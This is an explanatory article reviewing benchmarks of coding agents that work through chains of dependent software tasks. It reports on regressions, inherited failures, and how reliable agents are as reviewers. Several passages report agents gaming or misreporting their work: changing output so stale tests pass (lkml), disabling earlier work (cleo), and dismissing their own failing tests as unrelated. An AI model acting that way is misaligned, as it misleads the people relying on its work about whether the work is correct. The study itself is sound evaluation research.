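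The ranking depended somewhat on γ. When later rounds counted for more, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen moved up, while those from OpenAI, MiniMax and DeepSeek moved down. Chen and colleagues suspect this reflects how the companies train their models, but did not test it.

Most models had a zero-regression rate below 25%, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%. If a task takes ten rounds and each is equally risky, an agent with a 25% rate breaks something in about one round in eight. These figures probably exaggerate how often agents break things in practice, because the programmer agent in SWE-CI can't run the tests before handing over its work, whereas an ordinary coding agent usually can. The benchmark also doesn't count the tests that the human developers presumably broke during those 233 days, so the agents' rates can't be compared with theirs.

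Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' code on the tasks the agents solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers' on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. Code from all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, a formula that penalises complicated code, among other things. The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents do the minimum a task requires, while people put effort into structure. That may be true, but the developers' extra lines probably also include features that no test covers, which the agents had no reason to build.

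### Turning a project's history into milestones

In SWE-CI, the architect decides what to request at each step. *EvoClaw* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead recovers a series of tasks from what developers actually did. Each task is a milestone, a group of commits that together complete one piece of functionality. The paper chose milestones because many single commits are trivial and whole releases combine hundreds of changes.

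Their system, DeepCommit, extracts the milestones in roughly this way:

1. It collects the commits between two releases of a project and drops those that don't change the program itself, such as edits to documentation.
2. It uses Git's record of which commit last changed each line to work out which commits build on which.
3. An agent picks out "seed" commits that begin a new piece of work. Other agents gather related commits around each seed, until every commit belongs to exactly one milestone.
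4. Agents record which milestones depend on which, and split any that are too large.
5. Agents rebuild the program one milestone at a time. If a milestone's changes conflict with the code, it probably depends on another that should have come first, so they add the missing link.
6. The system runs the project's tests three times before and after each milestone, and removes any that give inconsistent results.

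An agent then wrote a requirements document for each milestone, based on the developers' patch, and people revised it. The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in Python, Java, TypeScript, Go and Rust. On average, the developers changed 27 files and 570 lines per milestone.

One milestone moves go-zero, a framework for web services, to a new version of its Redis database library. The old version called one function before each database command and another after it. The new version uses a single function that wraps the command, so the agent has to reorganise the code that times commands and logs slow ones. SWE-CI cannot include a job like this because Chen and colleagues chose only periods when a project's outside libraries stayed the same.

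The agent works through a project's milestones in one long session. A milestone appears in the agent's queue once the agent has submitted all the milestones it depends on. At each submission, the benchmark copies the code and runs hidden tests on the copy, while the agent continues from its own version. The agent can't change what it has submitted, but it can still fix an old mistake while working on a later milestone.

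### Adding features and breaking old ones

Each milestone has its own score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of the tests for the new work that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the tests it broke:

`precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)`

If a milestone has eight new tests and an agent gets six of them to pass but breaks seven old ones, its recall is 6/8, or 75%, and its precision is 7/14, or 50%. The score is 60%, the harmonic mean of the two, which is a kind of average that stays close to the lower number. The benchmark also counts a milestone as resolved if all new and old tests pass.

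A program can mostly work and still score low on this benchmark, because precision drops sharply when even a small share of the old tests break. A milestone has about 17 new tests on average and more than 6,200 old ones. If an agent got all 17 new tests to pass but a single bug broke 50 old ones, more than 99% of the old tests would still pass, yet the agent's precision would be 26% and its score 42%.

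### From 80% to 38%

Deng and colleagues tested 12 models in four harnesses. When agents did each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code, the leading models scored above 80%. When they had to continue from their own code, the best score was 38.0%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands. The table gives each model's results in its own company's harness, or in OpenHands for Kimi and MiniMax:

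| Model | Score | Recall | Precision | Milestones resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | 56.3% | 37.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 47.6% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.9% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.9% | 40.8% | 28.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | 32.7% | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 42.1% | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 37.2% | 21.6% | 11.0% |
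| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 45.8% | 20.9% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.2% | 31.4% | 26.3% | 8.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 17.6% | 34.6% | 22.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | 28.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 13.5% | 26.7% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

The last column is a share of milestones, but a plain-language summary of *EvoClaw* for the machine-learning conference ICML gives the top figure as a share of projects. Most of the milestones agents resolved came early in a project or depended on few other milestones.

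The drop was largest on scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% on the continuous series. On the chat program Element, Gemini 3 Flash working on separate milestones beat every model that worked continuously, including much more expensive ones.

Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate throughout a project, but their precision soon stopped improving, which held their scores down. In *EvoClaw*, a guest post on the OpenHands blog, Deng and Chen project that even Claude Opus 4.6's score would level off at about 45%, however long the series. The curve they fitted always levels off, so they assumed a ceiling and used the data only to estimate its height.

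Two examples from Deng and colleagues show how a reasonable edit can break the rules of the program around it. Dubbo, a Java framework, has a chain of resolvers, components that can each claim an argument and supply its value. One milestone required the last resolver to stop trying to decode stream arguments. The developers put the check in the function that supplies the value, so the resolver still claimed the argument and the framework could fill it in. The agent put the check in the function that decides whether to claim the argument, so no resolver claimed it and three old tests failed.

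The other example comes from Nushell, a command-line program with its own scripting language. The agent had to make the compiler report an error when a script uses `break` outside a loop, with an exception for one known false alarm. It suppressed the error in every block of code and deleted the function that checks whether the compiler is inside a loop. The tests still passed because another function happened to catch the misplaced `break`, but anyone who later needs the deleted check will have to write it again.

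To find out how such mistakes spread, Deng and colleagues tracked every test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke until the agent repaired it or the series of milestones ended. Late in a project, a growing share of the problems were inherited failures, tests that were already failing when the milestone started. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the original cause of each one, attributing about 57% to faulty logic in the right place and the rest to missing pieces or unnecessary changes. So agents in this benchmark more often got an edit wrong than left it out. However, the percentage counts every later effect of a mistake, so a few bugs could account for much of it. Deng and colleagues also don't report checking the labels against human judgments.

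Running tests more often did not reliably help. GPT-5.2-Codex rarely ran any and had the lowest score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ran them excessively and scored only about average. The worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files without testing in between.

### How far to trust the gap

The score of over 80% on separate milestones is partly a result of how the researchers built the benchmark. People had a strong agent try each milestone alone, looked at the tests it failed, and added any information missing from the requirements document. They repeated this until leading models scored 80% to 90%. This is a sensible way to remove unfair tasks, but it tunes the documents to agents working in isolation. Still, these revisions can't explain most of a gap of more than 40 points, because the first round moved scores by only about 5 points and the second by at most 2.

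The small number of projects is a bigger limitation. The continuous scores come from only seven series, and one bad mistake early in a series can lower every score after it, so the differences between models in the middle of the table mean little. SWE-CI has more projects, but with 100 tasks, a zero-regression rate of 25% is consistent with a true rate from about 18% to 34%. Its changes are also small for a test of long-term maintenance. A task can involve as few as 500 lines of source code, or about seven lines per commit over an average period. Deng and colleagues put its typical change at about 60 lines, compared with 570 for their own milestones. A program that changes so little may never reach the point where a poor design makes further changes difficult.

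The results also come from models that are no longer the best available. The newest in the table came out in early 2026, and agents have since improved a great deal on isolated tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of an earlier benchmark, reports in October that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of its tasks. Researchers still use SWE-Milestone as a test, for example in *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents. But the fall from 80% to 38% compares early-2026 models with themselves, and late-2026 models could score considerably higher in continuous work.

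Neither benchmark can fully distinguish failures caused by a harder task from failures caused by a worse starting point. In the eight-test example, running two jobs at once still fails after round 2. The agent's new way of recording job states may have made that feature harder to add, or it may have been the hardest of the three all along. EvoScore would be the same either way. Chen and colleagues found that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of their 20 models, and they suggest that this is because agents finish the easy requirements first. If they are right, some of what looks like the effect of earlier bad code is due to the remaining requirements being harder.

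SWE-Milestone does better because agents attempt the same milestones in both settings, so harder features can't explain the gap. But three things change when an agent works continuously: it starts from its own code, it has a long session behind it that the harness has repeatedly summarised, and tests it broke earlier may count against it again at each later milestone. The long session may have helped at first, since agents midway through a project already knew the code and needed about 17% fewer steps than when they did the same milestones separately. Later experiments, including *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), aimed to separate the difficulty of a task from the effect of the code an agent inherits.

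## Continuing from an agent's own code or from the developers' code

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026) isolates the effect of an agent's own earlier code on its later work. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, gives an agent the same task twice, once starting from the code that the project's developers had written by then and once from code containing the agent's own earlier changes. Each run begins in a fresh session with the same model, instructions, limits and hidden tests, so any consistent difference between the two results is due to the agent's earlier changes.

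The benchmark has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three tasks taken from past changes to a project, in their original order. The first task starts from the same code in both settings, so only the second and third can show an effect of continuing from the agent's own code. Of these 200 later tasks, 145 extend, modify or depend on earlier ones. The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models each, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs rather than 2,000, because one combination of system and model has results for only 98 episodes.

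### Replaying the developers' changes

Developers sometimes change their minds. If the third change in an episode lifts a limit that the first one introduced, an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will fail the first task's tests. To avoid blaming agents for this, the researchers replayed the developers' own patches:

1. They applied the first patch and ran the first task's tests.
2. They applied the second patch and ran the tests for both tasks.
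3. They applied the third patch and ran the tests for all three.

When a later patch deliberately changed some behaviour, the researchers retired the old tests for it from that point on. They kept an episode only if every other test passed at every step. So if an earlier test fails on the agent's version of the code, the cause is something the agent did or failed to do. The developers wrote the tests for 192 of the 300 tasks, and the researchers wrote the rest from the task instructions, without looking at the developers' patches.

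### A mistake that the agent copied

One episode comes from unidiff, a Python library that reads patches. It normally reads a patch from a file, line by line, and each line ends with an invisible newline character. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch from a piece of text instead.

The developers wrapped the text in `StringIO`, a standard Python tool that makes text behave like an open file, which kept the newlines. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used `splitlines()`, which splits the text into lines and drops the newlines. The agent's code failed the hidden tests, but nobody told the agent.

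The second task was to let the library's main constructor accept text too. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code, but used `splitlines()` again and failed when it started from its own. In both runs it apparently followed the nearest example. Doing so normally helps keep a program consistent, but when the agent started from its own code, it repeated the same bug in a second place.

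### What the agents' history cost

All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer later tasks when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. The loss averaged 5.6 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 to 9.5. Each system attempted each task only once per setting, so luck decided some of the differences between the two settings. But luck does not explain the later losses, because on the first tasks, where both runs started from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better. The gap also grew, from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

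The loss is larger when the agent must also keep all the earlier tests passing. Agents met this standard in 33.6% of runs that started from the developers' code and 19.6% of runs that started from their own, a gap of 14.0 points. In 346 pairs of runs, only the one that started from the developers' code succeeded, and in 66, only the one that started from the agent's code did. No combination got all three tasks fully correct in more than 24% of its episodes.

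The researchers then divided the pairs by the state of the agent's code at the start of the task:

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| All earlier tests pass, and the new task is not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

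"Success" here means that the new task's tests and all the earlier ones pass. The 1.9% is so low partly because an agent that inherited a failing test had to fix it to succeed, although its instructions did not mention the failure and it could not see the test. But agents also did worse on the new task itself when the code they started from was already failing, as shown in the last column, which leaves out the earlier tests.

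Two-thirds of the later tasks began with such failures, and much of that share comes from agents not solving the earlier tasks. They solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks were bound to start with a failing test. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next run started without that feature. In another 38%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly. A further 26% involved missing names or mismatched arguments, and some of those may have been reasonable designs that used different names from the ones in the tests. When the researchers counted only incorrect behaviour, agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task.

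### Failing tests and badly designed code

An earlier change can make later work harder by breaking something or by leaving working code that is hard to maintain. In the video company's program, the agent that added pausing broke the function that cancels jobs, so whoever takes the next task has to deal with that failure. If the agent had instead left the old "running" field alone and added a second field for paused jobs, cancelling would still work and every test would pass, but each job's state would be stored in two places. Anyone who later added scheduled jobs would have to find every function that reads either field and keep the two fields consistent.

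A team can find the first problem by running all the old tests after every change. The agent can fix it most easily right away, before anything depends on the mistake. Tests can't detect the second problem, so someone has to read the code to find the duplication and reorganise it.

SWE-Maintain mainly found that its agents did worse when they inherited code that failed earlier tests, but were not measurably hurt by drift in the code's style or structure. When the inherited code passed all its earlier tests, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', though the data are consistent with anything from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. The researchers therefore advise teams to keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every agent change. They say that protecting later work does not require reviewing agents' code for "style or structural drift".

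The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The 2.7 points come from the measure that includes the earlier tests. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, and the loss could be as large as 3.8 points. The 619 pairs also come from easier tasks. Agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the tasks where the agents' own code was failing. The result therefore applies to agents that have done well so far, and a struggling agent might write code that passes its tests but is still a mess.

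The researchers also give an example of code that passed its tests but caused trouble later. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a library that reads timetables for recurring jobs, work under Python 3, which removed the `xrange` function. The developers defined `xrange` again for the whole file, while the agent replaced only the calls that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history used `xrange`, and 8 of the third task's 10 tests failed in the agent's version because the name did not exist. The example is a little unfair to the agent, since the new code was written for the developers' file and anyone adding it to the agent's version would have seen the error at once.

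### Small changes to small programs

The typical developers' patch in SWE-Maintain changes 17 lines in one file, and the typical project has 1,744 lines. If an agent's two earlier changes were about that size, they would make up roughly 2% of the program by the third task. People wrote the rest and chose its design. So the experiment shows that two small patches from an agent do little harm to a design that people made. It can't show what happens when agents write most of a program, including its structure.

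A poor design may not matter much in such a small program, because an agent can read all the code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared six pairs of cleaner and messier codebases on 33 tasks. Agents finished their tasks as often in the messier versions, though cleaner code reduced the "footprint the agent left doing it". Design decay, which Lehman studied over many releases, may also take far more than three steps to appear.

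Some other benchmarks use longer or more closely connected sequences. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) built *ChainSWE* from 100 chains of three to five bug repairs that overlap in the same files, functions or classes. They also ran each repair from both the developers' code and the agent's own, so the SWE-Maintain paper is wrong to say that ChainSWE cannot separate a task's difficulty from the code an agent inherits. Averaged over seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the developers had made the earlier repairs and 36.5% when the agents had. In one chain, an agent fixing a bug rewrote three files it did not need to change. The next bug was in two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

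That loss is four times SWE-Maintain's 5.6 points. The overlapping repairs may explain some of it, because they force an agent to work in the same code it changed before. Another possible cause is that the developers' version also included their tests for the earlier bugs, which an agent could run to check its work. Jin and colleagues did not report results separately for sound and failing code, so their experiment can't show which of the two problems caused the loss.

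*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over up to 15 rounds. When they started from a reference version of the program, agents passed 52% to 57% of rounds 3 to 8. When they continued from their own code, they passed 46.7% of first rounds, 21.3% of fifth rounds and 7.7% of tenth rounds, even with four attempts at each task. The benchmark stops an attempt at its first failure and scores every later round as zero, so these figures would fall in much the same way even if the agents' working code were as good as the reference. The decline alone doesn't show that their code got harder to build on.

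### Writing the same functions again

The strongest evidence that sound agent code can still be a worse starting point comes from Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their method, CodeThread, turns a task from an existing benchmark into two:

1. It takes the code from which the task starts and deletes the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving their names and arguments.
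2. A model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it again.
3. The case counts only if the agent's version passes all the existing tests and does not already solve the original task.
4. The same agent then attempts the original task on the human code and on its own version.

The third step removes known failures, so any remaining gap must come from problems the existing tests miss. Patel and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Agents did worse continuing from their own code than from the developers' code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The average drop was smallest for bug fixes (4 points) and largest for refactorings (8 points).

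Chance affects these results too. The two runs ended differently in 454 cases, and in 36% of those the run that continued from the agent's code succeeded. If the choice of starting code had no effect, that share should be about half, so the disadvantage of continuing from the agent's code is probably real, but it is modest.

Patel and colleagues then looked for its cause. Standard measures of code complexity and verbosity did not predict which of the agent's versions would be harder to build on. Changes the agent had made to how a function checks its input or handles errors were a better predictor. With such changes, the odds that only the run on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, one human-written function refuses a call with two lists as arguments, but the agent's version accepted the lists and returned a result. The existing tests did not catch the difference,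 but it made the agent fail one of the tests for the follow-on task.

The agent's function behaved incorrectly from the start and the existing tests missed it, so this is not a case of bad design. Cases like this narrow the disagreement with SWE-Maintain, because "sound" in both experiments only means that the code passes its tests. Rerunning the old tests after every change would not have found this mistake, but comparing the new function with the old one on unusual inputs, as some teams do when they port a program, might have. However, when Patel and colleagues used a model to judge failures, it attributed only 21% of those it examined to such changes in behaviour. It judged 74% to be unrelated to them, and hard-to-maintain code may account for some of those.

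Several things could make CodeThread's gap larger than SWE-Maintain's. Its models are older, and its biggest drop occurred on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve changes to about five files on average. Models may also have memorised some of the developers' repairs, which fit the human code and may not fit the agent's version. In a later experiment with newer models, Cuadron and Gupta found that building on verified agent code lowered scores by an average of only one point, and by at most 3.6. CodeThread could also understate the problem, because it specified every function's name and arguments in advance. The agents therefore could not divide up the work badly, and Parnas held that this division is what makes a program easy or hard to change.

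## Twenty requests in a row with nobody checking

Few experiments show what happens when an agent carries out a long series of requests and nobody checks its work. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 successive changes to one small web server, but ends a run at the agent's first failure. BOBA-Bench, by Cuadron and Gupta at Amazon, continues after failures. It has 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Ten models attempted each chain eight times without being told whether any of their work was right.

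### From a project's history to a chain

The benchmark builds its chains in four stages:

1. A program goes through a project's commits from the oldest onwards and groups them until a group has changed both the tests and the source code. It runs the project's tests before and after the developers' change. If at least one test fails before and passes after, the group becomes a request. If not, the program adds more commits to it.
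2. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, writes a description of the required behaviour from the new tests, the commit messages and any linked issues. It names the functions that the tests call, but it never sees the developers' code and may not mention the tests.
3. Three models from different companies compare each description with its tests. If any of them finds something missing, a model rewrites the description, and all three have to accept the new text.
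4. Twenty consecutive requests form a chain. The developers' own changes must pass all the hidden tests at each of the 20 steps, in a copy of the project with no internet access.

In the last stage, some of the project copies failed the check, so Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 repair them by editing only the file that sets up the software. An audit then found copies containing code that changed a test's result from "pass" to "fail", so that it appeared to fail before the developers' change, as a new test should. The check had been running inside the container that the edited file set up. Cuadron and Gupta discarded 32 copies and moved the grader to a separate container.

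A typical request changes 73 lines in three files, and about three-quarters of the later requests use something that an earlier one introduced. A typical program starts with about 1,200 lines, and the developers' 20 changes add about 2,200. Agents often write much of the program in BOBA-Bench, whereas in SWE-Maintain the agent's earlier changes were a tiny part of it.

Each request starts a new conversation on the code that the previous one left. The agent doesn't remember the earlier requests or know that it is in a chain. It submits its work when it thinks it has finished. The grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all the earlier ones, except tests for behaviour that the developers later changed. It records a silent miss if the new request's tests fail, and it also counts regressions. The next request follows regardless of the results.

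### Results for ten models

| Model | Every test passes after request 20 | Same, with no failure along the way | Chains with a regression | Requests completed inside chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
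| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

The ten models finished 51% of chains on average, and the middle seven are mostly too close to rank. All ten ran in the same minimal harness. Four of them also ran 58 of the chains in Codex CLI, OpenHands and another harness called pi, and none finished more chains there than in the minimal harness.

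At least one of a model's eight attempts succeeded in 71% of chains on average. Somebody without the hidden tests can't tell which attempt succeeded, so this doesn't help them.

The 95% that Cuadron and Gupta report for requests taken one at a time doesn't conflict with the table's last column, because those requests start from code in which everything works. Inside a chain, a request counts as completed only if the earlier requests' tests pass too, so an agent can do the new work correctly and still fall short because of a mistake from six requests ago. In the first attempt at each chain, 73% of requests ended with every test passing. In another 18%, the agent broke nothing new but an old failure remained. Something new went wrong in about 9%.

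### A small error rate, twenty times over

As long as everything before it was sound, a request went wrong about 4.6% of the time, averaged over the ten models. The chance that it goes right is 0.954, and the chance that 20 in a row do is

`0.954 × 0.954 × … × 0.954 = 0.954^20 ≈ 0.39`

So about 39% of chains should finish without a failure, which is about what the benchmark found. The same formula predicts that 79% of chains are still clean after five requests and 62% after ten. It also works for individual models. Opus 5.5 had a failure rate of about 2.8%, which predicts 57% clean chains, and 56% of its first attempts were clean. Opus 4.8 had a failure rate of about 6%, which predicts 29%, and 28% were clean.

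Most chains would therefore fail even if agents got no worse as a chain went on. For 90% of chains to succeed, the failure rate would have to drop to about one request in 190.

The formula treats every request as equally risky, but some are much harder than others, and some may have unfair tests. On the first attempt, all ten models finished the same 46 chains, and none finished 44 others. If the models had failed independently, each number would be below one. When two models failed in the same chain, their first failures were on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance.

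### Repairs that nobody asked for

The models finished more than 39% of the chains because the final grade covers only the code after request 20. Of the 2,800 first attempts, 1,697 had a failure at some point, but 360 of those ended with every test passing again. Those 360 are 13% of all attempts, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between 39% and 51%.

One of the repairs was to lkml, a Python library that reads and writes a data-modelling language. Request 2 asked for output in the form `name {`, without a colon, and Fable 5 wrote it correctly. At request 4, it ran the project's tests, and two failed because they were older and still expected a colon. Fable 5 noted that the problem was outside its request, but it added the colon "so all tests pass" and broke what requests 2 and 3 had asked for. After request 7, the output was correct again. This chain counts as finished in the table's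 first column of results but not in the second.

Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those that did usually recovered within a request or two. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which features develop through successive stages, found that agents did not detect their earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

### How the mistakes got through

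Two requests to cleo, a library for building command-line programs, show how an agent can undo its own work. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels placed above a Python function to give it extra behaviour. Each one, used alone, had to register the function as a command. GPT-5.6 wrote them and passed. Request 9 was to let programmers stack all three on one function, and it didn't mention a decorator used alone.

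In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve. It found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That commit was its own work on request 8. It rewrote two of the decorators so that they did nothing on their own. The new test passed, as did all 41 tests in the repository that covered that part of the program, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing to the end of the chain. Across all models, half of the attempts at request 9 passed.

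Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 read all 4,787 failures from the first attempts and label their causes. They describe four:

- Breaking behaviour that the request didn't ask to change, as in cleo, accounted for 28% of failures and 44% of each chain's first failures.
- Leaving out part of the request accounted for 14%.
- Getting the logic wrong, or writing correct code that the program never reaches, accounted for 18%.
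- Trusting their own tests is how agents let the other mistakes through. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, and 59% of the silent misses followed a passing run.

Most of the remaining failures looked like faults in the benchmark. The labels are rough, since two models agreed on only 55% of the failures they both labelled in an earlier round.

The last cause doesn't depend on these labels. Requests failed their hidden tests 8.6% of the time overall and 8.3% after a passing run, so the agent could learn almost nothing from a passing run. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another benchmark in which agents build on their own code, suggests why. An agent bases its tests on its own reading of the request, so if it misreads the request, code with the same mistake passes. Tests the agent didn't write can also cover too little. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 was writing software to lay out web pages.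 It passed every test it could see but got the size of floats (elements, such as pictures, that text flows around) wrong. The visible tests included 2 on floats and the hidden ones 22.

Agents sometimes dismiss evidence of a problem. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests failing, and in 321 of them the agent described the failure as unrelated or pre-existing. Agents aren't always wrong to do this. The two failing tests in lkml really were out of date, and Fable 5 broke its earlier work by treating them as valid.

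### When the code underneath is already broken

Cuadron and Gupta compared how agents perform when they build on their own verified code and when they build on the developers' code. Each agent carried out the first few requests of a chain, retrying until each passed, and then attempted the next request on both versions. The gap averaged one point and did not grow steadily when measured after 4, 9 and 14 requests.

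Two choices favour this result. Even with retries, each model failed to build a sound base in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, so the comparison leaves out the projects where it struggled most. Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains in which a model had failed a hidden test when working from its own code but passed it when working from the developers' code, because they concluded that those tests relied on details of the developers' version that the descriptions didn't require. That is a good reason to drop a test, but dropping tests this way can only shrink the gap.

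Code that already contained failures was a much worse base. Averaged over the ten models, the next request succeeded this often:

| Earlier requests still failing | Next request succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| One | 88% |
| Two | 82% |
| Three or more | 74% |

Chains with several failures also tend to be harder, so the table overstates the effect of broken code. To allow for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on the developers' code. After a miss, Kimi K3 failed the next request's own tests 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.6% on the developers' code. The rates were 28.5% and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 21.8% and 13.1% for Fable 5, though Fable 5's difference could be chance. Broken code therefore raised the failure rate on the next request by roughly 9 to 19 points. This fits with SWE-Maintain, where the losses also came from code that failed earlier tests.

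The penalty appeared even when the next request didn't touch the same code as the missed one. That is odd if the harm comes from building directly on a mistake, but the estimates for those requests are too imprecise to conclude much.

### Agents as reviewers

A second agent could check each change before the next request arrives. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. A reviewer could write and run its own tests, and then had to accept the work, reject it or abstain.

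The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong ones, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of the pairs.

Suppose 9 of a team's 100 submissions are wrong, which is about the rate at which new mistakes appeared in the chains. Opus 5.5 would object to about 2 of the 9 wrong submissions and 7 of the 91 correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would object to about 5 of the wrong ones and 53 of the correct ones. With either reviewer, most objections would send someone to fix correct work.

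Reviewers were also more likely to accept wrong implementations that they had written themselves. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. This is a reason for caution about having copies of one model review each other, as in the Bun port, although Bun's reviewers could compare the new code with the old program and these reviewers could not.

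An accept-or-reject verdict can leave out problems the reviewer found. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested the Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model's comments named a specific problem with how the patch worked, but the model passed it anyway. In another 106, it passed the patch without raising any concern.

Running tests helps reviewers too, but mainly when a test fails. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a model wrote a test that failed on the old code, as it should, and then ran it on the patched code. Rejecting the patch when the test still failed was right 82% of the time, but accepting it when the test passed was right only 30% of the time, because one test covers so little. These percentages depend on how many of the patches were bad.

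### What "verification failed" is worth

Cuadron and Gupta next gave the agents correct feedback instead of another agent's opinion. If any request's hidden tests were failing after an agent finished a request, it got one chance to repair the code before the next request. The agent saw the request's description again, with a message that "external verification of your previous submission failed" but no explanation of what was wrong.

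With this message, the models finished 59% of chains on average instead of 51%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and seven of the ten were too large to attribute to chance. Without the message, agents fixed 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, and with it they fixed 28% to 60%. In separate runs, agents that had repaired a miss failed the next request about as rarely as they did on code that had never been wrong. But repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points, probably because the agent had to work out the code again before fixing it.

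Naming the failing tests was worth far more than repeating the message:

| Misses repaired | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| After one bare message | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| After up to four bare messages | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| After one message that named the failing tests | 44.5% | 37.1% |

An agent can use a test's name to work out where to look. In the cleo example, the name `test_argument_decorator` would have pointed straight to the decorator that GPT-5.6 had disabled. But more than half of the misses remained after the agent got a message with test names, and the repairs it made after those messages broke other tests more often.

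The checker doesn't have to be perfect. On a set of 100 chains, Cuadron and Gupta made it reject some correct work at random. When each agent worked in one long conversation, rejecting a tenth of the correct submissions lowered results by at most 2 points, and rejecting half of them erased most of the checker's benefit. False alarms did more harm with fresh conversations. Opus 5.5 finished 76% of the chains with a perfect checker, 67% when the checker rejected half of its correct work, and 69% with no checker. The strict reviewers in the previous experiment rejected about half of the correct work and missed about half of the mistakes, so agents would probably gain little from using one as the checker.

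Running the hidden tests once takes about 17 seconds and costs roughly a tenth of a cent in computing. In the earlier single-conversation runs, model fees averaged $9 to $22 per chain. Almost all the expense of checking therefore comes from writing the tests, which the projects' developers had already done.

For people who don't have tests, Cuadron and Gupta suggest trying out each feature before asking for the next one. That would catch many of the silent misses. But in 38.5% of the chains that failed, the first failure left the new feature working and broke only something older. A user who tried the stacked decorators in cleo would have found that they worked. To catch that mistake, someone would also have to recheck what the agent built earlier.

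### How far the 51% applies
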